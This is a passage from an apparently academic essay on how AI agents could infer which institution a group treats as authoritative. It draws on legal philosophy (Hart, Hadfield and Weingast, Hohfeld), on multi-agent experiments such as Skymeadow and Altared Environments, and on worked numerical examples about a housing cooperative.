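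Joseph Raz preferred to say that judges can have a duty to apply a standard that is not part of their own law. For example, a New York court sometimes has to apply a New Jersey statute to a contract between parties from the two states. As Kramer stresses, this does not make the statute New York law, because the rule of recognition identifies the laws that belong to a system, not everything its judges must apply. Similarly, the principle in *Riggs* could be one that the judges had to apply even though it was not part of their law.

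Which of these replies is correct matters little for forecasting whether Elmer will inherit, because under each of them the judges used the principle. A forecaster who thought that the court only checked formalities would have got the result wrong. Dworkin's objection is therefore more useful as advice about what an authority model should contain. The model should include the considerations that an institution treats as good reasons, with at least a rough idea of their weight, as well as the bodies whose enactments the institution recognises.

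### Two buyers and a cheating seller

Nothing so far explains why anyone would bother to punish a breach. Hadfield and Weingast start from this problem in *What is Law?* (2012). They say a legal order exists when an identifiable institution deliberately classifies some actions as wrongful and people largely avoid those actions as a result. They intentionally leave out the police and the state, and their examples of order without a central enforcer include medieval Iceland and California during the Gold Rush. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), they argue that a theorist who begins by assuming a state that enforces the rules, or people who like to obey them, leaves this problem unsolved.

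The 2012 model has one seller and two buyers, who pay in advance. The seller can sometimes save money at one buyer's expense. The saving outweighs the loss of one customer for a round, but not the loss of both, so only a joint boycott deters the seller. The buyers do not care about each other's welfare. Each also has her own idea of what counts as cheating, which others cannot easily discover. For instance, a manufacturer who keeps no stock minds a late delivery far more than one with a full warehouse.

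A simplified version with round numbers shows what an institution can add. Suppose the seller has delivered late to one of the buyers, and each buyer must decide separately whether to stay away next time. If both stay away, each gains 2 because the seller behaves better afterwards. A buyer who stays away alone loses 1, the profit she would have made on the purchase. A buyer who keeps buying gets 0. If p is the probability that the other buyer will stay away, staying away is worth 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, so a buyer should stay away when p is above one third.

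If neither buyer knows whether the other regards the delay as cheating, each may put p at 20 per cent. Staying away is then worth −0.4, so both keep buying and the seller faces no penalty. Suppose the merchants' guild publicly declares the delay wrongful, and each buyer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will follow the guild. Staying away is now worth 0.8, so both do it. The guild has authority over these buyers because its rulings raise p above one third, even though it cannot fine anyone or send anyone to collect a debt. If a passer-by declared the same thing and p stayed at 20 per cent, he would have no authority, even if he understood the case better than the guild.

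The gain of 2 depends on how often the guild agrees with the buyer. Suppose the goods are worth 10 to her and cost 8, and an undeterred seller cheats her with worthless goods in one round out of ten. Her average profit is 0.9 × 10 − 8, or 1 a round, which is what a boycott costs her. If the guild condemns three quarters of what she regards as cheating, and a joint boycott deters all of that cheating in later rounds, she saves 0.75 × 0.1 × 10, or 0.75 a round. If she values all future rounds together at four times the present one, the saving is worth 3, and subtracting the boycott's cost of 1 leaves a gain of 2.

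If the guild condemned only half of what she regards as cheating, the saving would be worth 2, and she would have to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other buyer would join a boycott. If it condemned only a quarter, she would gain nothing from a boycott even if she were certain the other buyer would join. Hadfield and Weingast call this agreement between the guild's judgments and a buyer's own *convergence*, and it need not be complete. A buyer may join a boycott over a delay that she considers harmless, because the guild usually protects her.

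A boycott, however, starts only after the seller has cheated, and it will not bring the money back. In the full model, a buyer joins the boycott to show that she still finds the institution worth supporting. If she kept buying, the seller and the other buyer would conclude that she no longer did. They would stop expecting joint boycotts, and she would lose the protection those boycotts give her. A single missed boycott is therefore enough to end the guild's authority. Hadfield and Weingast suspect that if buyers sometimes misread the rulings, they would wait for several missed boycotts before giving up on the guild, but they have not proved it. Their existence proof shows that such an arrangement can sustain itself once people hold the right beliefs, but it does not explain how people would come to hold them.

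### What the institution has to be like

Only some institutions could fill the guild's role. Hadfield and Weingast derive some of the necessary attributes from the model and use it to argue informally for others.

| Attribute | What it means | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | People can work out from past rulings or rules how the institution would classify a new case | Buyers cannot tell whether its future rulings will suit them |
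| Stability | The way it classifies conduct does not swing widely | Supporting it today brings no predictable benefit later |
| Prospectivity | Its announcements apply to future conduct | The seller cannot avoid wrongs that it learns of only afterwards |
| Congruence | It applies the rules as it announced them | The announcements no longer help anyone to predict rulings |
| Universality | It addresses the interests of everyone whose help a punishment needs | Those it leaves out have no reason to join in |
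| Clarity and uniqueness | Each case has one answer, and one body has the last word | Buyers act on different answers, and a missed boycott becomes hard to interpret |
| Impersonality and neutrality | The answer does not depend on who works it out, and the institution has no stake in it | Rulings become harder to predict |
| Openness | It reasons in public and hears the parties | It cannot take account of circumstances that only one party knows |

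These attributes resemble the lists that legal philosophers such as Lon Fuller drew up for the rule of law, but the justification is different. Philosophers usually defend neutrality as fair. In the model, it matters because a biased guild is harder to predict, and a buyer who cannot predict the guild cannot count on the other buyer. Two buyers could do without impersonal reasoning by asking the guild about each case, but the guild would not have time to answer thousands of traders.

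An institution can also satisfy universality without protecting everyone. If two noble buyers can deter the seller by themselves, the guild can ignore a third buyer who is a peasant, because the boycott works without the peasant. The arrangement remains stable even though the peasant gets no protection. A newcomer should therefore not assume that an institution with authority treats everyone alike. In the cooperative, the board's rules might reflect only the wishes of neighbours whose complaints the others take seriously.

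An agent could use the same attributes to estimate v for an institution it has just encountered. If the board contradicted itself twice last year, or changed the quiet hours to suit a party on the chairman's floor, the agent has reason to expect the board's next notice to influence fewer people. The model does not specify how much each attribute matters in real groups, so the agent would still have to learn the weights from experience.

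### Officials as players

Adding a police force to this market changes less than one might expect, because the people who enforce a law choose what to do just as the people subject to it do. The economist Kaushik Basu made this argument in *Prelude to Political Economy* (2000) and developed it in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018). A parking fine, for example, takes effect only if a constable writes the ticket and a magistrate upholds it. Printing a statute does not alter what drivers, constables or magistrates are physically able to do, so it changes their conduct only if it changes what they expect of one another. Economists often leave out the enforcers' choices by treating a new law as a change in prices, so that a fine of 50 simply makes illegal parking more expensive.

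Suppose a constable finds writing a ticket a nuisance, but would find a reprimand for not writing it five times as bad. He writes it if he thinks the chance of a reprimand is above one fifth. His sergeant makes a similar calculation about the inspector, and the inspector about those above her. The chain doesn't need a final enforcer whom nobody watches, because the people at the top also depend on subordinates and citizens who may stop cooperating. Basu concludes that any pattern of conduct a law can bring about could also arise without it, if people came to hold the same expectations some other way. The law helps them settle on one of several possible patterns.

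This argument matters to a newcomer who knows that a rule about bicycles is valid and that the caretaker has the power to enforce it. The rule may still have no effect if the caretaker expects the board to ignore what he does about it and the neighbours expect him to do nothing. An authority model therefore needs to estimate whether each official will act, as well as record what each is allowed to do.

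### Acceptance and expectation

Hadfield and Weingast present their work as an extension of Hart's. An institution that can deliberately announce, clarify and change what counts as wrongful fits his idea of a system with secondary rules. But Hart's officials accept a common standard, while the buyers in the model act on what they expect each other to do and need not think the guild deserves to be followed.

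How much the two accounts differ depends on how much acceptance requires. Hart thought that officials could accept a system out of long-term self-interest, habit, or a wish to do as others do. Howarth and Stark go further in their reading of him, arguing that an official who disapproves of the constitution still takes the internal point of view if she keeps her disapproval to herself, and that successfully simulating approval is as good as really approving. On this reading, an official who applies the test only because her colleagues will, and criticises those who don't, already accepts it.

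There is still a difference when people misjudge each other. Suppose every neighbour privately thinks the board's notices settle the matter but believes the others ignore them. Each may then keep quiet about someone playing the cello late at night, expecting no support for a complaint. If instead every neighbour thinks the board is ridiculous but expects the others to back it, the cello may well draw complaints. In both cases, expectations predict the sanctions better than private opinions do. An *authoritative institution* is one whose rulings members in fact follow when they comply and sanction, so the board is authoritative only in the second case.

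Acceptance may matter more after somebody defies the board and gets away with it. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, members take an unpunished breach as evidence that support has gone, so they withdraw theirs. People who accept a standard in Hart's sense see the same breach as a lapse, and they may criticise both the player and the neighbours who let her off. One unpunished late cello session could therefore end the quiet hours in a building where expectations alone sustained them, but have little effect where the neighbours also thought the rule binding. An agent that stored only v, and not what supports it, would make the same forecast for both buildings. Real groups probably have both kinds of support, and an agent could plausibly tell them apart by watching what members say about a breach when they have nothing to gain by complaining.

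The accounts also differ on whom a newcomer should study. Hart's second requirement, acceptance, applies only to officials. He thought a legal system could survive even if they alone took the internal point of view and everyone else merely obeyed, although he called such a society "deplorably sheeplike". Hadfield and Weingast's account depends on the people who have to take part in the punishment. An agent should study the officials first in a town with a reliable police force, but it will learn more from the neighbours in the cooperative, where the usual penalty is an angry word from one of them.

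### Whether a predictor must accept the rules

Kaplan points out that outsiders can take the internal point of view by judging conduct by a group's standard, and that an insider can take a purely predictive attitude, as the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man" does. The internal point of view need not be moral either. A dinner guest can think it a breach of etiquette to pass the port to the right without thinking it a moral matter.

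A predictor does not need to accept the rules, just as the woman with the cello could think the board absurd and still predict her neighbours' complaints. Accepting the rules might even make predictions worse. An anthropologist who converts to a priest's religion may become worse at predicting which rituals he will call defective if she starts to assume that he shares her view of them.

Knowlton, in *HLA Hart's Concept of Law and the Problem with Computerized Officials*, argues that computers could not be officials in Hart's sense because they cannot accept secondary rules. Her argument applies to systems that hold office, not to those that only forecast what officeholders will do. She thinks people accept a rule either because they take the internal point of view or because they fear the consequences of breaking it, and she assumes that computers feel no fear. The internal point of view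 includes self-criticism, which she thinks nobody can program. On her account, a computer may register that an output was wrong but cannot reflect on why. Knowlton also mentions a different argument by Brian Sheppard, that acknowledging a reason requires some capacity to disregard it, weigh it against others or follow it.

Her example is a computerised legislature that monitors the public and makes a pattern of behaviour law once departures from it provoke enough hostility. Knowlton objects that it would not understand why people conform. A more practical defect is that it could never change a norm ahead of public opinion, because it enacts only what people already enforce. Deliberate change is the purpose of Hart's rules of change. A court in which every judge decided by forecasting how the others would decide would also have trouble. The judges' forecasts might settle on almost anything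 unless a text or a line of precedents gave them a common starting point. Basu's argument suggests that a text could do this, so such a court might work, but it would depend on that starting point for every new question.

The claim that computers cannot accept rules is weaker than these practical worries. On Howarth and Stark's reading, officials' acceptance matters because they correct one another and so keep to the same test. A computer would contribute to this as a human official does if it applied the test, objected when others departed from it, and withdrew its own rulings that failed it. Developers have trained language models to criticise and revise their own drafts against written principles, so they can program at least the outward part of self-criticism. Someone who thinks acceptance requires a conscious attitude can still deny that the computer accepts anything, but Hart's explanation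 of how officials keep a system uniform does not seem to need that attitude.

Whether people would follow such an official is a separate question. Canalli (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the model of rules*, uses Hart's theory to ask whether an AI could perform the legal reasoning of a human judge. Even if an AI did that perfectly, people might still ignore its rulings. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, considers this possibility by comparing law with surgery. Patients care whether an operation succeeds, whoever or whatever performs it, but Avery argues that law's authority may rest on practices of deliberation and justification that are closely tied to human participation. He also cites evidence that people see law as less authoritative when a machine wrote it. If that holds in a particular group, the authority model should include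 who wrote a ruling, because identically worded rulings by a human and a machine will have different values of v.

However, it is not always easy to say who wrote a judgment. In 2023 the English judge Colin Birss said that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had put the answer in a judgment because it matched the paragraph he was about to write. On Hart's account, ChatGPT's answer gained force only when a judge with the power to give judgment adopted it. On Hadfield and Weingast's account, it gained force only once he had used it, and only if people expected one another to act on what he had signed.

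## Learning which institution a group follows

In the cooperative, both the board and a residents' committee that three neighbours founded last spring post notices by the letterboxes. The notices look equally official, and this month the two bodies disagree about quiet hours. The statutes mention only the board, but the neighbours may have stopped following it. The woman with the cello can find out which body they follow by comparing what each has announced with what the neighbours then did and complained about.

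The agent tries to identify the authoritative institution by inferring whose announcements predict the group's norm. A first-order learner would use the same evidence to infer the norm itself. The agent can reuse what it learned about the institution when the norm changes.

### Chieftains in Skymeadow

In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) built an agent that makes this inference and placed it in Skymeadow, a simulated farming village. The villagers can harvest apples, bananas, peaches, oranges or plums. At the start of each time step, one or more chieftains announce which fruit everyone should pick. The chieftains are *classification institutions*, Hadfield and Weingast's term for any process that labels conduct as punishable or not for a group. The villagers then talk, harvest and sometimes criticise one another. The established villagers' behaviour is hard-coded,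 while the agent is a newcomer that runs on GPT-4. It is told that it should be a good citizen and that the village does better if everyone picks the same fruit, but not which chieftain the others follow.

GPT-4 first proposes some actions, such as picking a banana. A component called the *normative module* then has GPT-4 predict whether the village would criticise each action, and whether each chieftain would. If a chieftain's predicted verdict differs from the village's, the module gives that chieftain less weight. The newcomer then uses the verdicts of the chieftains it has come to trust to judge what criticism to expect, and counts that criticism against an action when choosing what to do.

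Earlier agents, such as Vinitsky and colleagues', learned from sanctions that everyone could see. Sarkar and colleagues point out that real sanctions are often private, so a learner may see too few of them to train on. But a chieftain makes an announcement at every time step, so a newcomer who knows which chieftain the group follows can classify each harvest before anyone is criticised.

The module's weak point is that GPT-4 predicts the villagers' verdict used in the comparison, so if the prediction is wrong, the error passes into the weights. Li and colleagues later found that much stronger models learn little from seeing other agents penalised, which makes such errors likely in messier settings.

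### Halving the weights

The agent changes the weights using the Weighted Majority Algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994. Every forecaster starts with the same weight and loses a fixed fraction of it after each error. To make a forecast, the agent adds up the weights on each side and picks the side with the larger total.

Suppose the woman with the cello has notes on five disputed cases and applies the method to the board and the committee. She gives each body a starting weight of 1, then halves a body's weight whenever the neighbours' reaction contradicts it.

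| What happened | Board | Committee | Neighbours | Board's weight | Committee's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine at a quarter past ten | Allowed | Forbidden | Silent | 1 | 1/2 |
| Guitar at twenty to eleven | Allowed | Forbidden | Silent | 1 | 1/4 |
| Drilling on a Sunday | Forbidden | Allowed | Complained | 1 | 1/8 |
| Party in the courtyard | Allowed | Forbidden | Complained | 1/2 | 1/8 |
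| Football in the hallway | Forbidden | Allowed | Complained | 1/2 | 1/16 |

The board was wrong once and the committee four times, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/16, or 89 and 11 per cent of the total. If they disagree about the cello, she should go with the board.

These percentages are shares of a vote, but Bayes' rule gives the same ones if she assumes that the neighbours follow one of the two bodies, with equal odds at the start, and react as that body says two thirds of the time. Each case then counts two to one in favour of the body that got it right. Four cases for the board and one for the committee give odds of eight to one for the board, which is again 89 per cent. If she thought the neighbours reacted as their body says nine times in ten, each case would count nine to one, and the same record would make her more than 99.8 per cent sure of the board. Halving is therefore a cautious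 choice for a group that follows its authority closely.

The two bodies disagreed in all five cases. When they agree, she learns nothing about which of them the neighbours follow. Suppose both forbid drilling at two in the morning, somebody drills, and the neighbours complain. Neither body was wrong, so the weights stay at 1/2 and 1/16. If the neighbours had said nothing, both would have been wrong, and the weights would have fallen to 1/4 and 1/32, which is still 89 per cent against 11. She could learn a great deal about drilling from a thousand such nights, but the ratio would not change. Sensible authorities agree about most conduct, so a newcomer may observe a group for years and see only a handful of cases that help her work out which authority it follows.

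The algorithm also limits how often she can be wrong. Whenever the weighted vote gives a wrong forecast, the institutions that forecast wrongly held at least half the total weight, so halving their weights leaves at most three quarters of the total. An institution that has made m errors has a weight of (1/2)^m. If there are n institutions and she has made M wrong forecasts, then (1/2)^m ≤ n × (3/4)^M, which gives M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ n). If the best institution errs once, she makes at most four wrong forecasts with two institutions and at most 18 with a hundred.

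This limit is only as good as the best institution on her list. If the neighbours ignore both bodies, she may be wrong about half the time. If a chieftain is the only institution on the list, the problem is worse, because he keeps all the weight however often he is wrong. She can fix this by adding a forecaster that ignores announcements and predicts from past conduct, as a first-order learner does. If that forecaster ends up with most of the weight, the group probably has no institution worth following.

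A high weight shows that an institution's announcements predict sanctions, but they could do so without causing them. If the committee only announced what the neighbours already did, it would have a perfect record, and the neighbours might still ignore it the first time it asked for something new. The most informative announcements are therefore those that went against an existing habit. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) uses a measure with the same weakness. In its simulations, 18 language-model agents propose how others should divide their labour, and an agent gets a higher authority score the more closely the others' final decisions match its proposals. An agent could therefore score well by proposing what the others were about to do anyway.

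### Why follow a chieftain at all

Sarkar and colleagues justify the module with game theorist Robert Aumann's concept of a *correlated equilibrium*. Players see a signal that assigns each of them an action, and none of them can gain by departing from it as long as the others follow it. Traffic lights work this way for drivers who want to avoid a crash.

The paper separates two games. In the harvesting game, a villager may gain by picking a different fruit from everyone else. In the sanctioning game, each villager decides which harvests to criticise, and criticism leaves its target worse off. If picking the wrong fruit gains a villager 2 and the resulting criticism takes away 3, the villager loses 1 overall. A great many schemes of punishment could sustain cooperation in a game repeated indefinitely, so the villagers have to settle on the same one, and a chieftain's announcement can settle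 it for them.

In symbols, an institution produces a correlated equilibrium of the sanctioning game if

E[vᵢ(Cᵢ\*, C₋ᵢ\*)] > E[vᵢ(Cᵢ′, C₋ᵢ\*)]

for every villager i and every alternative Cᵢ′. Here Cᵢ\* is the institution's classification as villager i applies it, C₋ᵢ\* is the same classification as everyone else applies it, and vᵢ is what i gets from the sanctioning game. The E takes the average over the institution's possible announcements. The usual definition only requires that no alternative does better, while this one requires every alternative to do worse.

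Suppose a villager gets 1 for criticising the same harvests as the others and −1 for criticising different ones. If the others follow Chieftain Ophilia, she gets 1 by following Ophilia too. If she follows a rival who picks his fruit at random, the two chieftains' announcements match one time in five, so she averages 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6. Ophilia therefore satisfies the condition, but so would the rival if the others followed him. The inequality holds for any chieftain whom everybody else follows, so a newcomer cannot use it to work out which chieftain that is and has to learn it from the villagers.

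The experiments do not test whether villagers benefit from following a chieftain. The established villagers criticise because they are programmed to, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not look closely at the incentives to comply or to punish.

### What the newcomer picked

In the first experiment, a single chieftain called for apples, but the established villagers all picked some other fruit and criticised anyone who picked apples. With only one established villager, the newcomer with the module often picked apples, and did so more often when there were more kinds of fruit. This was a reasonable mistake, since one of the two others in the village, the chieftain, wanted apples. With five established villagers, the newcomer almost stopped picking apples, while a baseline agent without the module still picked them often despite the criticism.

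The second experiment had several chieftains, and every established villager followed the same one. The newcomer with the module picked that chieftain's fruit at least 90 per cent of the time in every version. The baseline agent often failed to settle on it, especially when there were few villagers to criticise its mistakes. Sarkar and colleagues measured the choices once the newcomer's behaviour had settled, after four to eight time steps, and repeated each version three times.

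These results support the claim that an authority model helps, at least for GPT-4, but a much simpler agent might have done just as well. In the paper's accompanying transcript, Ophilia calls for apples in every round and nearly everybody picks bananas. A newcomer that copied the previous round's most popular fruit would have fitted in from the second round on, even if it hadn't noticed that there was a chieftain. Separating the two strategies would require the chieftain whom the villagers follow to name a random fruit each round. A copier would then match the village one time in five, while a newcomer who knew whom to follow could match it every time.

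The comparison with the baseline also doesn't isolate the effect of having a theory of institutions. The module's questions made GPT-4 consider whether the village would criticise it, and that reminder alone may explain some of the improvement. A baseline with only the questions about the village would have shown how much the questions about chieftains added.

The villagers also made the inference unusually easy. In the transcript they warn each other against neglecting bananas "just because of Chieftain Ophilia's orders", and in another example a villager criticizes someone for disobeying her. A language model can take such remarks as evidence of who has authority. The neighbours in the cooperative are more likely to complain about the noise without mentioning the board.

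### An altar with one colour

*Altared Environments* (Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning, in which agents start with no knowledge and learn by trial and reward. Sixteen agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. An agent earns 2 points for eating a berry of its preferred colour and 1 point for any other. Planting earns nothing, so each agent has an incentive to leave it to others. Berries ripen faster when more of the field is a single colour, so the group does best if it settles on one.

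Agents can also zap each other, which costs the target 10 points. The experiment compares three conditions:

- **Free sanctioning.** Zapping costs the zapper nothing and earns it nothing.
- **Hidden rule.** An agent gains 10 points for zapping one that has not planted red, and loses 10 for zapping one that has. Nothing in the field displays this rule, which follows a design from the 2022 study by Raphael Köster and others.
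- **Altar.** The rewards are the same, but a patch in the middle of the field shows red berries. An agent that steps on it carries the image in its memory from then on.

The altar group earned the most, counting only berries eaten and penalties received, and it stayed ahead of the hidden-rule group throughout training. Under free sanctioning, the agents never agreed on a colour. Once trained, the altar and hidden-rule groups both turned more than 95 per cent of the field into one colour by the middle of an episode. These two groups differed in how many agents did their share. Several agents in the hidden-rule group still planted nothing or another colour. That group had also largely stopped punishing its members, whereas the altar group punished shirkers increasingly often during training.

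The agents in this experiment did not have to find out whether the group followed the altar, because the program rewarded every agent for punishing in accordance with it. This gave the altar authority from the start. In Skymeadow, by contrast, a chieftain had authority only if the villagers acted on her word. An altar that the other agents ignored, or two altars showing different colours, would have been a harder test.

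It is also unclear why the altar helped. *Altared Environments* suggests that agents learned to connect the displayed colour with the rewards for punishing. But the altar showed red in every episode, so its colour added no information to the rewards, and an agent could have learned to punish anyone who wasn't red without ever looking at it. The display may have made learning easier in some other way, for instance by giving the network a stored image to compare with the colour of the agent in front of it. Training with a colour that changed between episodes would show whether the agents had learned to consult the altar or only to favour red. The paper proposes such a study, and another with several institutions that contradict each other.

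### When the group changes allegiance

Later work has mostly studied other questions. The debating communities that Wynn and colleagues built have normative modules but no chieftains. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), language models repeatedly chose between an institution that punishes and one that does not. Models that grew more cooperative soon joined the punishing institution almost unanimously, and models that grew less cooperative left it. The models were choosing an institution for themselves, so they did not have to work out which one an established group followed.

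*EAIR* (2026), a study of language models in simulated companies, tests whether a reviewer defers to a title. The reviewer receives the same wrong conclusion from a vice-president of engineering, a senior lawyer, an intern or an unlabelled agent. Over 480 episodes, the outcome depended on whether the reviewer had opened the underlying records, not on who reported the conclusion. This is some evidence against deference to senior titles, but the reviewers had no colleagues to watch, so they could not learn whose judgement the company followed. *PAVE* (2026) comes closest to studying a change of authority. In its simulated space, an authority's deterrent effect lingers after enforcement stops, but the authority fades rather than passing to somebody else.

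Nobody seems to have published a follow-up to Skymeadow in which the villagers switch from one chieftain to another halfway through. The halving rule suggests that the module would adapt slowly, and more slowly the better the old authority's record. Suppose the neighbours in the cooperative start to follow the committee when the board's weight is 1/2 and the committee's is 1/16. After three more disputes the weights are equal, and after a fourth the committee's is larger. But if the board had been right in fifty disputes and the committee in none, the committee would need fifty-one new disputes to overtake it.

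She could avoid this by never letting one body's weight fall below a hundredth of the other's. The committee would then overtake the board after seven disputes in the committee's favour, however long the board had been in charge. But she would always have some doubt about the board, even if the neighbours had followed it faithfully for decades. How much doubt is sensible depends on how often groups change allegiance, which she cannot learn from the algorithm.

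### Planning while unsure

The newcomers so far learn from whatever happens around them. A newcomer can also learn by acting, either by asking the caretaker or by playing the cello one evening to see what happens. Hadfield and two of her co-authors on the altar experiment have described this problem as a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is a standard model of planning in which an agent takes an action in one state, receives a reward and moves to another state. In the Bayes-adaptive version, the agent is uncertain about its surroundings. It assigns probabilities to the possibilities and treats these as part of the state, so it can plan for how its beliefs will change.

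The unknown in this case is the normative environment, θ = (C, σ, π\*). C labels each action in each state as permissible or impermissible. σ gives the probability of each possible response when members see a violation, such as complaining or keeping quiet. π\* is the pattern of conduct that the group has settled into, and no member can gain by departing from it alone. The reward Rθ(s, a) is what the action brings the agent materially, less the sanctions it can expect if θ is true. After observing o, the agent updates its belief b by the same multiplication and rescaling that a first-order learner applies to a list of rules:

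b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(o | s, a, θ)

Suppose the woman with the cello thinks the probability v that the neighbours follow the board's new hour is 0.4. An evening of playing is worth 1 to her, and a complaint is worth −2. As before, the chance of a complaint is 10 per cent if they follow the new hour and 80 per cent if they follow the old one, so the expected value of playing is 0.8 in the first case and −0.6 in the second. Weighted by v, the average is −0.04, so she would not play if she considered only tonight.

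But she will live there for at least another thirty evenings. If she plays tonight, there is a 48 per cent chance that nobody complains, which would raise v to 0.75 and make each later evening worth 0.45 on average. Playing tonight and continuing only if nobody complains is therefore worth −0.04 + 0.48 × 29 × 0.45, or about 6.2, so the experiment is worth making even though she expects a slight loss on the first night.

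This leads to a measure of how good a newcomer is. An agent is *ε-normatively competent* over a range of groups if it does within ε of what it could have done had it known θ from the start. Taking the average over a distribution μ of groups, the condition is

E_θ∼μ[Vθ(informed agent) − Vθ(newcomer)] ≤ ε

where Vθ is the total reward an agent can expect if θ is true. If the woman knew which hour the neighbours went by, she would play on all thirty evenings in the good case and never in the bad one, which is worth 9.6 on average. Her plan falls short by about 3.4. She could reduce the gap by continuing to learn from later complaints, but if breaking a rule is the only way to discover it, no newcomer can close the gap completely. Hadfield and her co-authors hope that human groups have enough in common, including institutions that are easy to identify, to keep ε small. That is a hypothesis and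 they present it as one.

Authority can enter through C if the state includes what each institution has announced, though no part of θ is called an institution. In a village with two chieftains and five fruits, there are 25 possible pairs of announcements. An agent with no concept of authority would have to learn separately what the village permits after each pair. An agent that considers only two hypotheses, that the village follows Ophilia or that it follows her rival, can work out what is permitted after all 25 pairs from one time step in which the chieftains disagree, provided the villagers never lapse. This example shows more clearly than either experiment why authority models help, but it depends on the village following one chieftain in everything. If neighbours follow a board's rules on noise but ignore its rules on bicycles, the agent would need a separate hypothesis for each subject.

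The agents in the simulated orchard also had to plan while unsure of the norms, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had them switch between pursuing rewards and fulfilling obligations. Their uncertainty covered which rules held, but not how others would respond to a breach or whose announcements might change the rules.

A competent agent may still break rules when no one is watching, so Hadfield and her co-authors add a measure of compliance called *sanction regret*. It counts how many more impermissible actions an agent takes than it would under π\*, giving less weight to later ones. If the woman plays at midnight while all the neighbours are on holiday, she risks no complaint and loses no reward, but her sanction regret goes up.

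### Asking an institution directly

An agent would not need to do much of this inference if it could ask an authoritative source what the group permits. Hadfield and her co-authors propose building such sources for AI agents, starting from existing services such as the certificate authorities that verify the identity of websites. A certificate authority might also certify that an agent meets a standard of conduct, and revoke the certificate if the agent stops meeting it. Reputation networks, like the rating systems on shopping platforms, could record how an agent has behaved.

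In a new proposal called the *Model Specification Institution*, citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write a document of standards and revise it as circumstances changed. AI developers would not choose the members of these bodies. The institution would turn the document into examples and scoring models for training agents. It would also run a service that an agent could query before acting to find out how the community would classify the action.

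In one example, an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer receives a message from a local official urging it to drop one of them. If the official's complaint is that the supplier opposed his re-election, the agent probably needs only a general standard against yielding to political pressure, adopted by a retailers' trade association. If the complaint is about unfair labour practices, the agent needs to know whether a court has found any and whether the regulations are in dispute. The service could refer that question to a human jury, or predict what such a jury would decide, based on cases that real juries had considered.

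A service of this kind would answer questions about C, the classification. An agent that has to predict sanctions also needs σ and π\*, which depend on what other people and agents do with the answer. When Li and colleagues supplied the norm in NormGym, the program was certain to punish every breach. A retailers' association has no such power over customers, regulators or rival suppliers. If two associations published different standards, the agent would have to work out which one its trading partners followed, as in Skymeadow.

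*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns that populations of AI agents may develop informal conventions and hierarchies, which can reinforce or circumvent the formal rules. Designers should therefore monitor how agents behave under the rules and revise the rules in response. An individual agent could likewise give the official service a weight, as the newcomer does with a chieftain, and reduce it whenever other agents' reactions contradict the service's answer.

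## Representing who has the power to change which rule

Once the woman with the cello knows that her neighbours follow the board, she still has to decide which of its notices matter. Her authority model therefore has to break each power into its parts. The entries for the cooperative's two rule-making bodies might look like this.

| | Board | Members' meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The five board members together | All members of the cooperative |
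| Kind of act | Posting a signed notice | Passing a resolution |
| Subject matter | The hours of quiet | The statutes, including the board's powers |
| Procedure | A majority vote, then 14 days between the notice and the change | A two-thirds majority |
| Limits | Quiet must begin between nine and midnight | Every member keeps one vote |
| Time | Changes apply only to the future | Changes may also apply to the past |

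A table like this is easy to program, but it doesn't explain what it means to have a power. Jones, Artikis and Pitt (2012), in *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, criticise an earlier computer model for the same omission. The model represents a power as a short record that names the kind of agent who holds it. In one example, any professor can exercise the power to oblige a student to write a conference paper. Jones and colleagues object that nobody can tell what the record has left out, because the model never spells out what exercising the power involves. They accept that programmers have to simplify, but want them to analyse the concept first.

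### A locked noticeboard

*Institutional power* is the capacity to change rules or statuses by an act that counts within a system as making that change. An agent can have institutional power, permission or physical ability without having the other two, although the three are easy to confuse.

Suppose the cooperative's notices hang in a locked glass case. A teenager can pick the lock and put up a notice that moves the quiet hours to midnight, but he has no permission to do so, and his notice would not change the hours. Another resident has permission to display a proposal for new hours, as all residents do, but she is in hospital and can't get to the case, and her proposal wouldn't change the hours either. The board has the power to change the hours by posting a notice, but it has lost the key, and the members' meeting has told it to leave the hours alone until autumn.

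The meeting ordered the board not to change the hour but left it the power to do so. If a locksmith opened the case and the board posted a notice despite the order, the hour would change and the members could reprimand the board. An agent that recorded only permissions would wrongly expect the hour to stay the same, and one that recorded only abilities would wrongly expect the teenager's notice to change it.

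The logician David Makinson gave a similar example of a priest whose church forbids him to marry a couple of mixed religion unless they promise to raise their children in the faith. If he marries them without the promise, he may be in trouble with his superiors, but the marriage is valid. King (2016) draws the same distinction for governments in *Governing Governance*. Treaties and human rights charters limit which laws a government should enact, and it risks punishment if it ignores them. Its own law-making procedures determine which laws it can enact at all.

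### Powers and liabilities

In a 1913 article, the American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld sorted legal relations into four pairs: claim and duty, privilege and no-claim, power and liability, and immunity and no-power. Whenever one person has one half of a pair, somebody else has the other half.

All four occur in the cooperative. After ten, the neighbours have a claim to quiet and the woman with the cello has a duty to keep quiet. Before ten, she has the privilege of playing and they have no claim that she stop. The board has a power over the quiet hours, so she has a *liability*, meaning only that the board can change her duties without her consent. She also has an immunity, because the board has no power to take away her vote. A newcomer who knows the claims and duties can behave correctly today, but to predict which duties might change and who could change them, she also needs to know the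 powers and immunities.

Powers can also determine what follows a breach. In *Contrary-to-Duty Rights*, Dong, van der Torre and Yu (2025) consider a tenant who owes rent on the first of the month and hasn't paid by the fifth. Under some leases, a late fee falls due automatically. Under others, the landlord has a power to declare a breach, and the tenant owes no fee until the landlord does so. The landlord and tenant may instead agree to move the date to the tenth. This gives the tenant an immunity, so the landlord can no longer declare a breach of the original date. But once the landlord has declared a breach, they can no longer revise the date for that month.

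An observer who sees unpaid rent and no late fee cannot tell whether the landlord is merely waiting or has agreed with the tenant on a new date. The landlord could still demand the fee tomorrow only if he is waiting. A first-order learner might take the missing fee as evidence that tenants may pay late.

### What counts as what

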